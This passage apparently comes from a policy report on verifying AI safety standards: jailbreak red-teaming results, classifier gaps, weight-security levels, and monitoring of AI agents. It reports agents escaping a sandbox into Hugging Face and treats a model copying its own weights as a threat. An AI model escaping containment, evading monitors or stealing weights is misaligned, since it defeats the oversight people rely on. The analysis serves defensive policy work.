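It is less clear how much harder the system had become to break. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell from about 19 per million attempts to 5, but the lower figure is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, we would expect 3.7 discoveries in that many attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of no more than one. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty payments partway through the series.

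The third system gives the strongest reason not to rely on a search that finds nothing. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. About 1,700 hours of testing also found no universal jailbreak in the production version. By the calculation used earlier for 3,000 hours, that result is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of work.

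A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two known jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one jailbreak and 32 percent with the other. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so a beginner who used the second jailbreak would get little reliable advice. But the difference between the two worried the researchers, who thought attackers could probably find others that reduced accuracy less.

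### Launching with known weaknesses

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. It hadn't established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. It wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

Testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, so Anthropic couldn't base its case on an unbroken classifier and instead relied on several layers of protection. It manually vetted any customer who would get the model without the classifiers, checking the organization's legitimacy and information security. It also prepared a range of responses for staff to choose from when someone reported a jailbreak.

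This is a reasonable way to meet a standard such as "robust to persistent attempts", as long as the layers work together. The classifier tests measured only one layer. To justify calling the safeguards sufficient, a reviewer would also need to know how often staff notice unreported jailbreaks and how much an attacker can learn before staff notice.

### Automated red-teaming in 2026

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated safety goals. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal red team that found more than all the participants in the company's bug bounties combined. In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic said it had met the goal with an automated system.

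It compared the system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The system attacked the same three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

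Comparing the automated system with the best human submission for each pair is a fairly demanding test, because it combines the strengths of many people. But it measures the system only against other attackers. The system could win by extracting a fifth of the dangerous detail where the best human had extracted a tenth, or nearly all of it where the human had extracted half. Those results would have very different implications for the safeguards, and Anthropic's announcement gave no scores that would distinguish them. Counting wins for each question also doesn't show whether any one jailbreak worked on most of the questions. Anthropic judged the findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties and planned a longer account.

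The result is better evidence of Anthropic's ability to test its safeguards than of whether they are sufficient. It is still valuable, because the company could now attack each new classifier thoroughly before using it, without waiting months for outsiders to try. If a new version were weaker than the last, staff could know within two days.

It also confirms that targets set in expert-hours can go out of date quickly. Attackers don't have Anthropic's automated system, and an attacker who sent thousands of suspicious requests might quickly lose their accounts. But the outside experts who broke the earlier classifiers were already using automated tools. A drafter could instead require safeguards to withstand the best available automated attack up to a stated cost, and have testers repeat the attack whenever the tools improve.

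Bounties have a different weakness, which is that people stop when the work no longer pays. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions. That covers 250 hours for someone who values their time at $100 an hour, and only if they are sure to succeed and be first. A reviewer would learn little from an unclaimed prize of that size about whether a group willing to work for six months could find a jailbreak. A company that wanted to use the unclaimed prize as evidence would have to publish how many skilled people tried, and for how long.

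### What government testers add

The time the British AI Security Institute needed to find a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. This is probably the best evidence that jailbreaking has become harder, because the same organization did the testing each time. But a determined attacker could easily spend several hours, and one of Anthropic's systems lasted far longer against bounty hunters, at 100 hours.

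Skill may explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reviews the risk report Anthropic published that August, which covers events up to mid-July. He inferred from it that the institute was much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks, and he doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what is possible. If he is right, a company that estimated its safety margin from bounties alone would have overestimated it. Anthropic's automated system may have changed the comparison since.

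The testers' access also explains some of this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both institutes direct access to its classifiers' scores. The testers could see how suspicious each attempt looked and adjust the next one. An ordinary user sees only that the model has refused, so a search that takes government testers five hours might take an outsider much longer. The extra time would offer some protection against attackers who have to find a jailbreak themselves, but not against those who read about one on a forum.

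Anthropic also reported that long collaboration let testers find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would. A finding that safeguards are sufficient should therefore count for less after one week of government testing than after a year of repeated attempts, even if the pass mark was the same.

Of the systems in these published tests, only the 2025 prototype and the later production version went through human red-teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype was unusable, and testers made fewer attempts on the production version than on any of the other three designs. These results are not strong evidence that a widely available model can resist jailbreaking for long.

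### Traffic that bypassed the classifiers

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the biological risk from its models as low but not negligible. It also disclosed a failure that no jailbreak test would have found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biological classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million exchanges in that period. Mowshowitz explains that they were hired to give feedback on the model's answers, and that their traffic was exempt because it was labeled "internal use".

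In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. Mowshowitz agreed that the contractors had probably not used the model for biological weapons. He thought that if someone did get past the classifiers, there was a good chance they had gone around them instead of using a jailbreak.

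A robustness score covers only the traffic that passes through the classifier. If a company blocks 999 of 1,000 attackers in its app but leaves another route to the model open, the 1 in 1,000 failure rate does not measure the total risk. The company could check for open routes by regularly sending a harmless test message, which the classifier should always block, through every route. If the model answered one, staff would know the same day that something was wrong.

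The August report also estimated the risk from new kinds of biological weapon, on the scale of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic put the chance that a given group would try to make one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance of use or accidental release at 5 to 20 percent per decade. At the top of each range, ten such groups would together pose a risk of about 2 percent per decade, which Anthropic treated as being at the high end of estimates. Mowshowitz objected that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. A reviewer who accepts his point would need to know how much a successful jailbreak raises that chance, which can't be determined from the hours spent on red-teaming.

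### Why cybersecurity is harder to guard

Classifiers suit biology fairly well because few ordinary users need the most dangerous information. In cybersecurity, however, a company looking for flaws in its own software may send almost the same request as someone planning to attack it. After Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in 2026, it said that it blocks clearly harmful uses, such as writing ransomware, and also high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network with permission. It intends to allow many lower-risk requests, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin".

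The 0.05 percent refusal rate in the earlier table was for classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on a less capable model, so it is weak evidence of how often this margin leads to refusals. The contrast with biology may also be shrinking, since Mowshowitz described the biology classifiers for Anthropic's most capable models as "draconian" too.

Unlike a weapons project, a serious cyberattack might need only one answer from a model, if that answer reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. "No universal jailbreak found" is therefore a poor target for cybersecurity, since even a narrow, unreliable jailbreak could produce that answer.

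Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that takes account of this. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level, for example if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they can't lower it. A commitment could use this kind of scale to set different deadlines, such as a day to fix a level 4 jailbreak and a month to fix a level 1.

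The scale measures how much a jailbreak helps beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This makes sense for a flaw that defenders already know about. But the scale shares a weakness with other marginal-risk reasoning, because a competitor's careless release would also lower the score.

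### Released weights

All these results apply only when the company runs the model on its own computers. If the weights are published, a determined user can remove the safeguards, so the hours needed to jailbreak the official app no longer indicate how much effort an attack takes.

Some released models have been easy to jailbreak even without retraining. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI tested R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. A developer could close much of that gap with better refusal training, but a skilled user could undo that training.

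For a model with published weights, a target has to concern what the model can do after an attacker modifies it. The developer might, for instance, leave dangerous biology out of the training data, then have testers spend a realistic budget trying to teach it to the model. If they succeeded cheaply, the developer would have to keep the weights private or show that the restored ability wasn't dangerous, because adding filters wouldn't meet the target.

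### Whether a found jailbreak is a failure

One argument for treating any universal jailbreak as a failure is that a single discovery can spread quickly. Another is that bounty hunters missed jailbreaks that better-equipped testers found, so the known ones are probably not the only ones. Mowshowitz goes further and objects to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He thinks a would-be attacker may be stuck on one or a few specific problems, in which case a single conversation could make a large difference.

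Defenders of imperfect safeguards answer that no defence is perfect and that an attacker has to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues offered a simple model of a multi-step project as an illustration. Based on their most successful tester, they assumed a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, and only partial information otherwise. Someone who needed detailed answers to ten independent steps would get them all about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). Real steps aren't independent, because a jailbreak that works for one question often works for similar ones. An attacker who fails can also try again.

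The other part of the defence is catching people who misuse the models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. This shows that monitoring catches some people, but not what share, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Anthropic says that it can maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

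Much of this disagreement is factual, and a better test could settle it. A government institute could give 100 teams working jailbreaks that the company doesn't know about. Each team would use ordinary accounts to collect answers to 200 harmless questions that the company has agreed to treat as dangerous. The company would know the test was coming that year, but not when, and it could close any account it found suspicious. If nearly every team lost access within its first ten answers, that would be good evidence that catching misuse can make up for a broken classifier. If most teams finished, the company could no longer rely on monitoring to excuse the jailbreak.

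The institute would also have to find out how much ten answers help. It could ask beginners to do a harmless laboratory project of similar difficulty, with one group getting no help from a model, another getting ten answers of their choice, and a third getting unlimited help. If ten answers were nearly as useful as unlimited help, Mowshowitz would be right about bottlenecks, and closing accounts after ten answers would be too slow. If they made almost no difference, a company could reasonably release a model that experts know how to jailbreak, provided it kept catching users that early. But even if none of the 100 teams finished, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent, which is 30 times what the developer in the worked example could accept.

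## Security standards defined by the attacker they must stop

A company can't recall stolen model weights the way it can repair a jailbroken app, so the outcome the public needs is that attempted thefts fail. A list of required safeguards is also easier to write for theft than for jailbreaks, because security engineers have decades of experience with measures that stop thieves.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the main attempt to combine outcome standards with prescribed safeguards. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and recommends measures for each level. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. A measure against a particular attack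 generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out that attack. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
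| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that hinders copying, an elite outside red team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Measures that no company could fully achieve in 2024, probably with help from national security agencies |

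RAND leaned towards prescribing safeguards because companies that define their own security needs can reach very different conclusions, which matters when the public would suffer from a theft. But it warned that a fixed list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses, and it called its own lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

### A company with every SL3 measure

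The company in the weapons example could satisfy a reviewer on every item of the SL3 list and still lose its weights to an SL3 attacker. The attacker could bribe two engineers who routinely approve each other's requests to copy the weights together, or find an unrecorded copy that a researcher left on a test server. RAND includes forgotten, less secure copies among its 38 routes. The list also calls for an "insider threat program", but that could be anything from an excellent program to an annual slide presentation.

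Even good security may not be enough against repeated attempts. RAND's feasibility ratings are for a single operation, and it notes that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. If a company has a 90 percent chance of stopping each of five independent operations, there is still a 41 percent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41). RAND says its security levels should "likely" thwart the attackers they are meant to stop, but it doesn't give a probability.

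A company can test itself against most SL3 attackers by paying a skilled team to behave like a criminal gang, or by giving the team an employee's account and seeing how far it gets. It can't do the same for the attackers in SL4 and SL5. A leading state may have a stock of flaws that the software's makers don't know about. It can also place a spy among job applicants or blackmail an engineer, which a hired tester can't legally do. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what these attackers could do than about what weaker ones could do.

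The lack of any known theft is also weak evidence that a company's security is working. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. At SL4 and above, the standard names the attacker a company should aim to stop, but a reviewer can directly check little except the company's security measures.

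### Which attacker for which model

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate that research. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

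Anthropic chose to defend against a stronger attacker at a similar biological threshold in 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard covered organized criminals and corporate spies, as SL3 does. The next year, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommended that the whole industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" at that threshold. Anthropic had used similar wording for ASL-2, its standard for ordinary models, but it also promised to maintain its own ASL-3 protections. The levels make the companies' disagreement easy to see, which two promises of "appropriate security" would not, but they don't settle which company is right.

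Version 3.0's recommendation of security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" covers both novel weapons and models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this recommendation. For models that could automate research, Anthropic adds that developers should also guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

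The required level of security depends on which plausible attackers remain outside a credible safety regime. Developers within such a regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats, so a treaty could lower the standard for a data centre even if nothing at the data centre changed. That is reasonable if the treaty works, but a security engineer would have to make a judgment about international politics to work out the requirement.

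Under the EU Code of Practice, each developer sets a "security goal" that names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. An appendix lists measures, such as encrypting the weights and restricting access to them, each tied to an objective. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much like under Australia's building code. But the developer chooses how strong an attacker to name beyond the minimum, so two companies could comply with quite different levels of security. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

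The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights. Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers didn't include the model. Leaving it out would be hard to justify after OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox in July 2026. Anyone who defines a standard by the attackers it must stop has to keep the list of attackers up to date.

### The ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It then said which attackers it meant:

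- In scope: hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees (with exceptions in a footnote), and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- Out of scope: state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws.

Anthropic excluded the second group because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the group's ability to do harm. This is a sensible way to choose which attackers the standard must stop, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. But it assumes that a state that steals the model will keep it to itself.

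To show it met the standard, Anthropic had to analyse the threats, follow recognized security frameworks, plan audits, and document how it would protect models on partners' systems. It named broad types of control, such as encryption and traps for intruders, and expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or related work. It promised to delete the weights if it could neither meet the standard nor find an equally good stopgap, such as an isolated network.

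### Eight days before the standard took effect

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May. The new version changed one footnote, on employees. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them.

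Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the word covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A researcher with no hacking skill would count as sophisticated if they could request access for an afternoon. The standard still covered employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its policy updates page and gave two reasons in the change log. One was that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from a theft. Few employees might be able to steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they didn't affect the risk much. The other was that the danger from a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job came mainly from sabotage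 by the model inside the company, which generally doesn't involve theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. People outside the company didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered, and he thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the company's defences can't stop an engineer from copying the weights, they may not stop a gang that has the engineer's password, and the requirement still covered gangs. RAND had similarly noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

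Anthropic's first reason is plausible as a comparison, since jailbreaks are far more common than thefts of weights. But one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. As for the second reason, if theft hardly matters for a model that can do a junior researcher's job, it is hard to see why the same policy required the ASL-3 security standard for such a model.

Because the policy named the attackers, the critics could compare two footnotes and say exactly which ones Anthropic no longer promised to stop. If the policy had promised only "strong security", Anthropic could have made the same decision without changing the text.

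Despite the names, people inside the company disagreed about what the standard meant. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, described the confusion in 2026. Some people thought that even technical employees with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't extend to sophisticated insiders, a version he judged achievable but not very ambitious. The May footnote adopted this second version, the easier standard to meet.

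### Limiting how fast data can leave

A limit on outbound data was one of the measures that received the most attention under the standard. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers to customers are small. If the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a thief who has broken in needs a long time to copy them out, which gives staff longer to notice.

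time needed = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave unnoticed

As an invented example, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and customers receive 4 megabytes of answers per second. A thief who could send out data at that rate unnoticed would copy the weights in less than six days. If staff would notice traffic more than 1 percent above normal, the theft would take about 19 months. If the thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size without ruining the model, it would take just under five months.

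The limit on outbound data supports the case for stating an outcome and leaving the means open. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of 17 kinds of security control it planned for ASL-3, and the list didn't include such a limit. RAND lists hardware-enforced limits only from SL4. A company following either list for this level could have left the measure out.

Yet Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably met the easier reading of its standard even without these limits. If he is right, the company put much effort into a measure that its amended promise didn't require. He considered the limits a pretty good bet, but worried that the focus on protecting weights had drawn effort away from duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

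A limit on outbound traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or stealing ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report, applies the five levels to the research knowledge behind a model, some of which an employee could pass on in a brief conversation. RAND calls the new framework "conditional" because it describes the protection a company would probably need if it wanted to stop a given attacker. RAND leaves it to others to decide whether the company should try to stop that attacker.

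### What could show that a company has reached a level

A security standard that names the attacker it must stop defines what kind of failure counts, but leaves open which measures are enough and how often the attacker may succeed. A reviewer therefore still needs evidence.

Intrusion tests are the most direct kind. The company could store a dummy file as large as the real weights, protect it the same way, and pay a team to copy it, starting from an ordinary engineer's account. One success would show that the company hadn't reached SL3, or at least that it had something to fix before claiming to. Failures are weaker evidence, because even if five independent campaigns all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent (at 95 percent confidence). To get that figure below 10 percent, the company would need 29 failed campaigns in a row. At four a year, that would take more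 than seven years, and the company's systems would have changed many times by then.

Auditors can establish whether the controls exist and whether staff use them. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to plan for auditors to check a sample of controls and for outside experts to validate its threat analysis. These checks would expose an insider-threat program that consists only of a slideshow. They might also reveal an unrecorded copy of the model weights on a test server, if the auditors searched for copies themselves instead of relying on the company's inventory. They probably wouldn't reveal that two engineers plan to take a bribe.

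A theft by a criminal gang would be strong evidence that a company was below SL3, but a year without a known theft would be only weak evidence that it met the standard. Near misses are more useful because they are more common. For example, the contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview didn't take the weights, but they got past access controls, and an investigator could check whether the systems that hold the weights had the same weakness.

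For SL4, the best available test would probably be an attack by a friendly government's hackers, who have some of the tools a hostile state would use. They might refuse to use their most valuable methods on a test, and would probably keep most of the results secret. But if they got in, the company could not justify claiming SL4, however many of the recommended measures it had installed.

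## What outsiders can verify under each kind of standard

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. In a multistate letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment "was, in fact, secure and isolated". An outsider could have correctly confirmed that OpenAI used a sandbox without learning whether it was secure.

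Suppose a company has promised to screen conversations with a classifier for help with biological weapons. It sells the model through its own app and a partner's cloud service, and it exempts some vetted laboratories from screening. An outsider could check four things:

- Existence: has the company built the classifier and put it into use?
- Coverage: does the classifier screen every conversation it should, including those on the partner's service, and are the approved laboratories the only customers who skip it?
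- Effectiveness: does it stop people who try to get past it?
- Acceptability: with the classifier and all the other safeguards in place, is the remaining risk low enough?

How the company worded its promise affects which of these a checker can settle and what access that takes.

| Standard | What a checker can establish | Access needed | How a developer could mislead the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
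| Prescribed safeguard: "screen every conversation" | Existence, and coverage with enough access | A test account and documents for existence; logs, a list of every route to the model, and engineers to question for coverage | Install a weak classifier, or leave a route off the list |
| Outcome standard: "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" | Effectiveness against the attackers tested | The model as customers get it, skilled testers, and records of every attempt | Hire weak testers, test a stricter version than it sells, or hide bad results |
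| Argument standard: "show that the risk is acceptably low" | Potentially all four, though acceptability remains a judgment | The full argument, the data behind it, and the staff who wrote it | Omit unfavourable evidence or hide a doubtful assumption |
| Comparative standard: "as good as leading rivals" | Whether the safeguard is better or worse than a rival's | The same tests on both products, and some of the rival's documents | Choose weak rivals, or compare only its best score |

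### Are prescribed safeguards easier to verify?

Outsiders can more easily verify that a prescribed safeguard exists than that an outcome standard has been met. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, says that its monitors send high-risk requests to a less capable model. If the product tells users when this happens, anyone with an account can confirm that a monitor exists by sending a suspicious request.

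Coverage is harder to verify. Suppose a checker picks 300 conversations at random from the company's logs and finds that the classifier screened them all. If 1 percent of logged conversations had gone unscreened, the chance of drawing none of them would be only about 5 percent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But the checker learns nothing about conversations missing from the logs. Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on 133 million exchanges with contractors, and a checker who sampled only customers' conversations would not have discovered this.

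For the exempted laboratories, the checker can compare the accounts that skip the classifier with the list of approved exemptions. Any account that skips it without approval is a breach. The partner's cloud service is harder to check because the partner may hold the logs and have its own customers' privacy to protect. The company can't promise access to records it doesn't control, so its contract with the partner would have to give the checker that access.

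Outsiders who confirm that a developer uses a named safeguard learn little about how well it works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released that February, describes a monitor with two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model decides which are dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model flagged 88.8 percent of the answers it should have, but only 24.1 percent of its flags were correct. Hired testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. The UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours that worked on roughly 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests when testers could try each request up to 200 times. OpenAI would have met a requirement to monitor conversations for cyber misuse whatever these results had been.

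A checker also has to confirm that the company tested the product it released. OpenAI's hired testers attacked the monitor while it was attached to earlier models and set to block every high-risk request. In the released product, logged-in users had high-risk capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. OpenAI disclosed both facts, but a reader who saw only the number of testing hours could easily have missed the difference.

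A narrow outcome standard is sometimes easier for outsiders to check than a prescribed safeguard, at least when the company has failed to meet it. Anyone with an ordinary account can disprove a claim that no universal jailbreak exists by finding one. The same person can't find out whether the company keeps its logs for 30 days unless the company lets them check. If the company does cooperate, prescribed safeguards are easier to confirm than outcome standards.

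### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and made it possible to penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. A month later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released it without the protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework hadn't required them for this model.

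The dispute concerns one row of a table in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI listed protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" among the safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, with no further condition in that column. In the risk column, it wrote that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could endanger its other safeguards "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had meant to require the misalignment protections only for models that also had this autonomy. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

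The text supports the Midas Project's reading, since the condition appears only where OpenAI explains the danger. But OpenAI's stated intent is plausible, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to sabotage anything. The framework also lets OpenAI cite "lack of autonomous capability" to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have argued that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have had to present the argument and its evidence in a Safeguards Report for its safety advisers to assess.

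The choice of reading also determined what an accuser had to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's system card was strong evidence of a breach. OpenAI wrote in it that its monitoring of internal use didn't operate in real time, and so couldn't prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. An accuser would still have had to show that the internal use was "large-scale".

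On OpenAI's reading, the accuser also had to show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied instead on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks.

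OpenAI classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy. If the framework had required the safeguards "unless OpenAI can rule out long-range autonomy", the missing test would have counted against OpenAI instead of its accuser.

Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty has become public. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the company's framework under the California law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. But the new document's table of cybersecurity tiers describes what models can do at each tier without listing the safeguards they need. OpenAI promises "appropriate"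 mitigations there, and calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". A watchdog with the same complaint about a later model would find it harder to identify a specific promise that OpenAI had broken.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. But this freedom gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans, since a company doesn't break its plan by leaving out a safeguard the plan never promised.

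### Targets with a clock or a count

A company can avoid some wording problems by promising to act within a time limit that a checker can measure. In August 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaced concerning activity. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's Control Room, the service that stops research jobs, adds at most 35 seconds. A checker with the logs can compare the recorded times with these limits.

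The starting point of the clock matters a great deal. If monitoring never surfaces an escape, the 30 minutes never begin, so a system that missed nine escapes out of ten could still meet the target every time. Activity can also go on for a while before anything checks it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer examines the most important training runs at the end of each of an agent's turns and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Suppose it gets there, the next check catches the problem, and every later stage takes as long as allowed:

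longest time from action to halt = 30 minutes (next check) + 30 (alert) + 30 (staff decision) + about 0.6 (stopping the job) ≈ 91 minutes

Until then, if a single turn lasted six hours, the wait for a check could be nearly six hours on its own.

OpenAI's reported results are more informative than its target because they include the time before the alert. The company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring running. According to Business Today, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had originally breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

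The September case is stronger evidence than the replay because staff had to respond to a real escape, while the replay used an incident that OpenAI already understood. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for Control Room, or figures for how many jobs it has stopped and how many false alerts led to a stop.

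A drafter could fix the main weakness by having outside testers stage escapes and time the response. For example, the company could promise that in at least 95 of 100 staged escapes, a person will begin investigating within 30 minutes of the first unauthorized connection. The testers would choose the times and systems without telling staff, and an escape that nobody noticed would count as a failure. The company would also have to report its false alarms, since otherwise it could pass by sending alerts constantly.

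Outsiders can also use counts to estimate how many cases a monitor misses. OpenAI has a more careful reviewer check a random 5 percent of the activity that passes its initial screening, although the most important training runs skip that screening. If the reviewer found three serious cases in the sample, the initial screening probably missed about 60 in all (3 ÷ 0.05), or more if the reviewer missed some too.

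Promises about coverage also need precise wording. In November OpenAI wrote that it monitored its most advanced models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. An outsider can disprove the claim about tools by finding one internal deployment that uses tools and isn't monitored. To disprove the claim about "most" settings, they would need to know what OpenAI counts as a setting and then count them all.

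### What redaction hides

Publishing everything about a safeguard would help people defeat it. For example, OpenAI's testers found 132 cases in which the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor failed to block something it should have, and attackers could use a public list of them. The system card therefore summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI says contained details unsuitable for disclosure.

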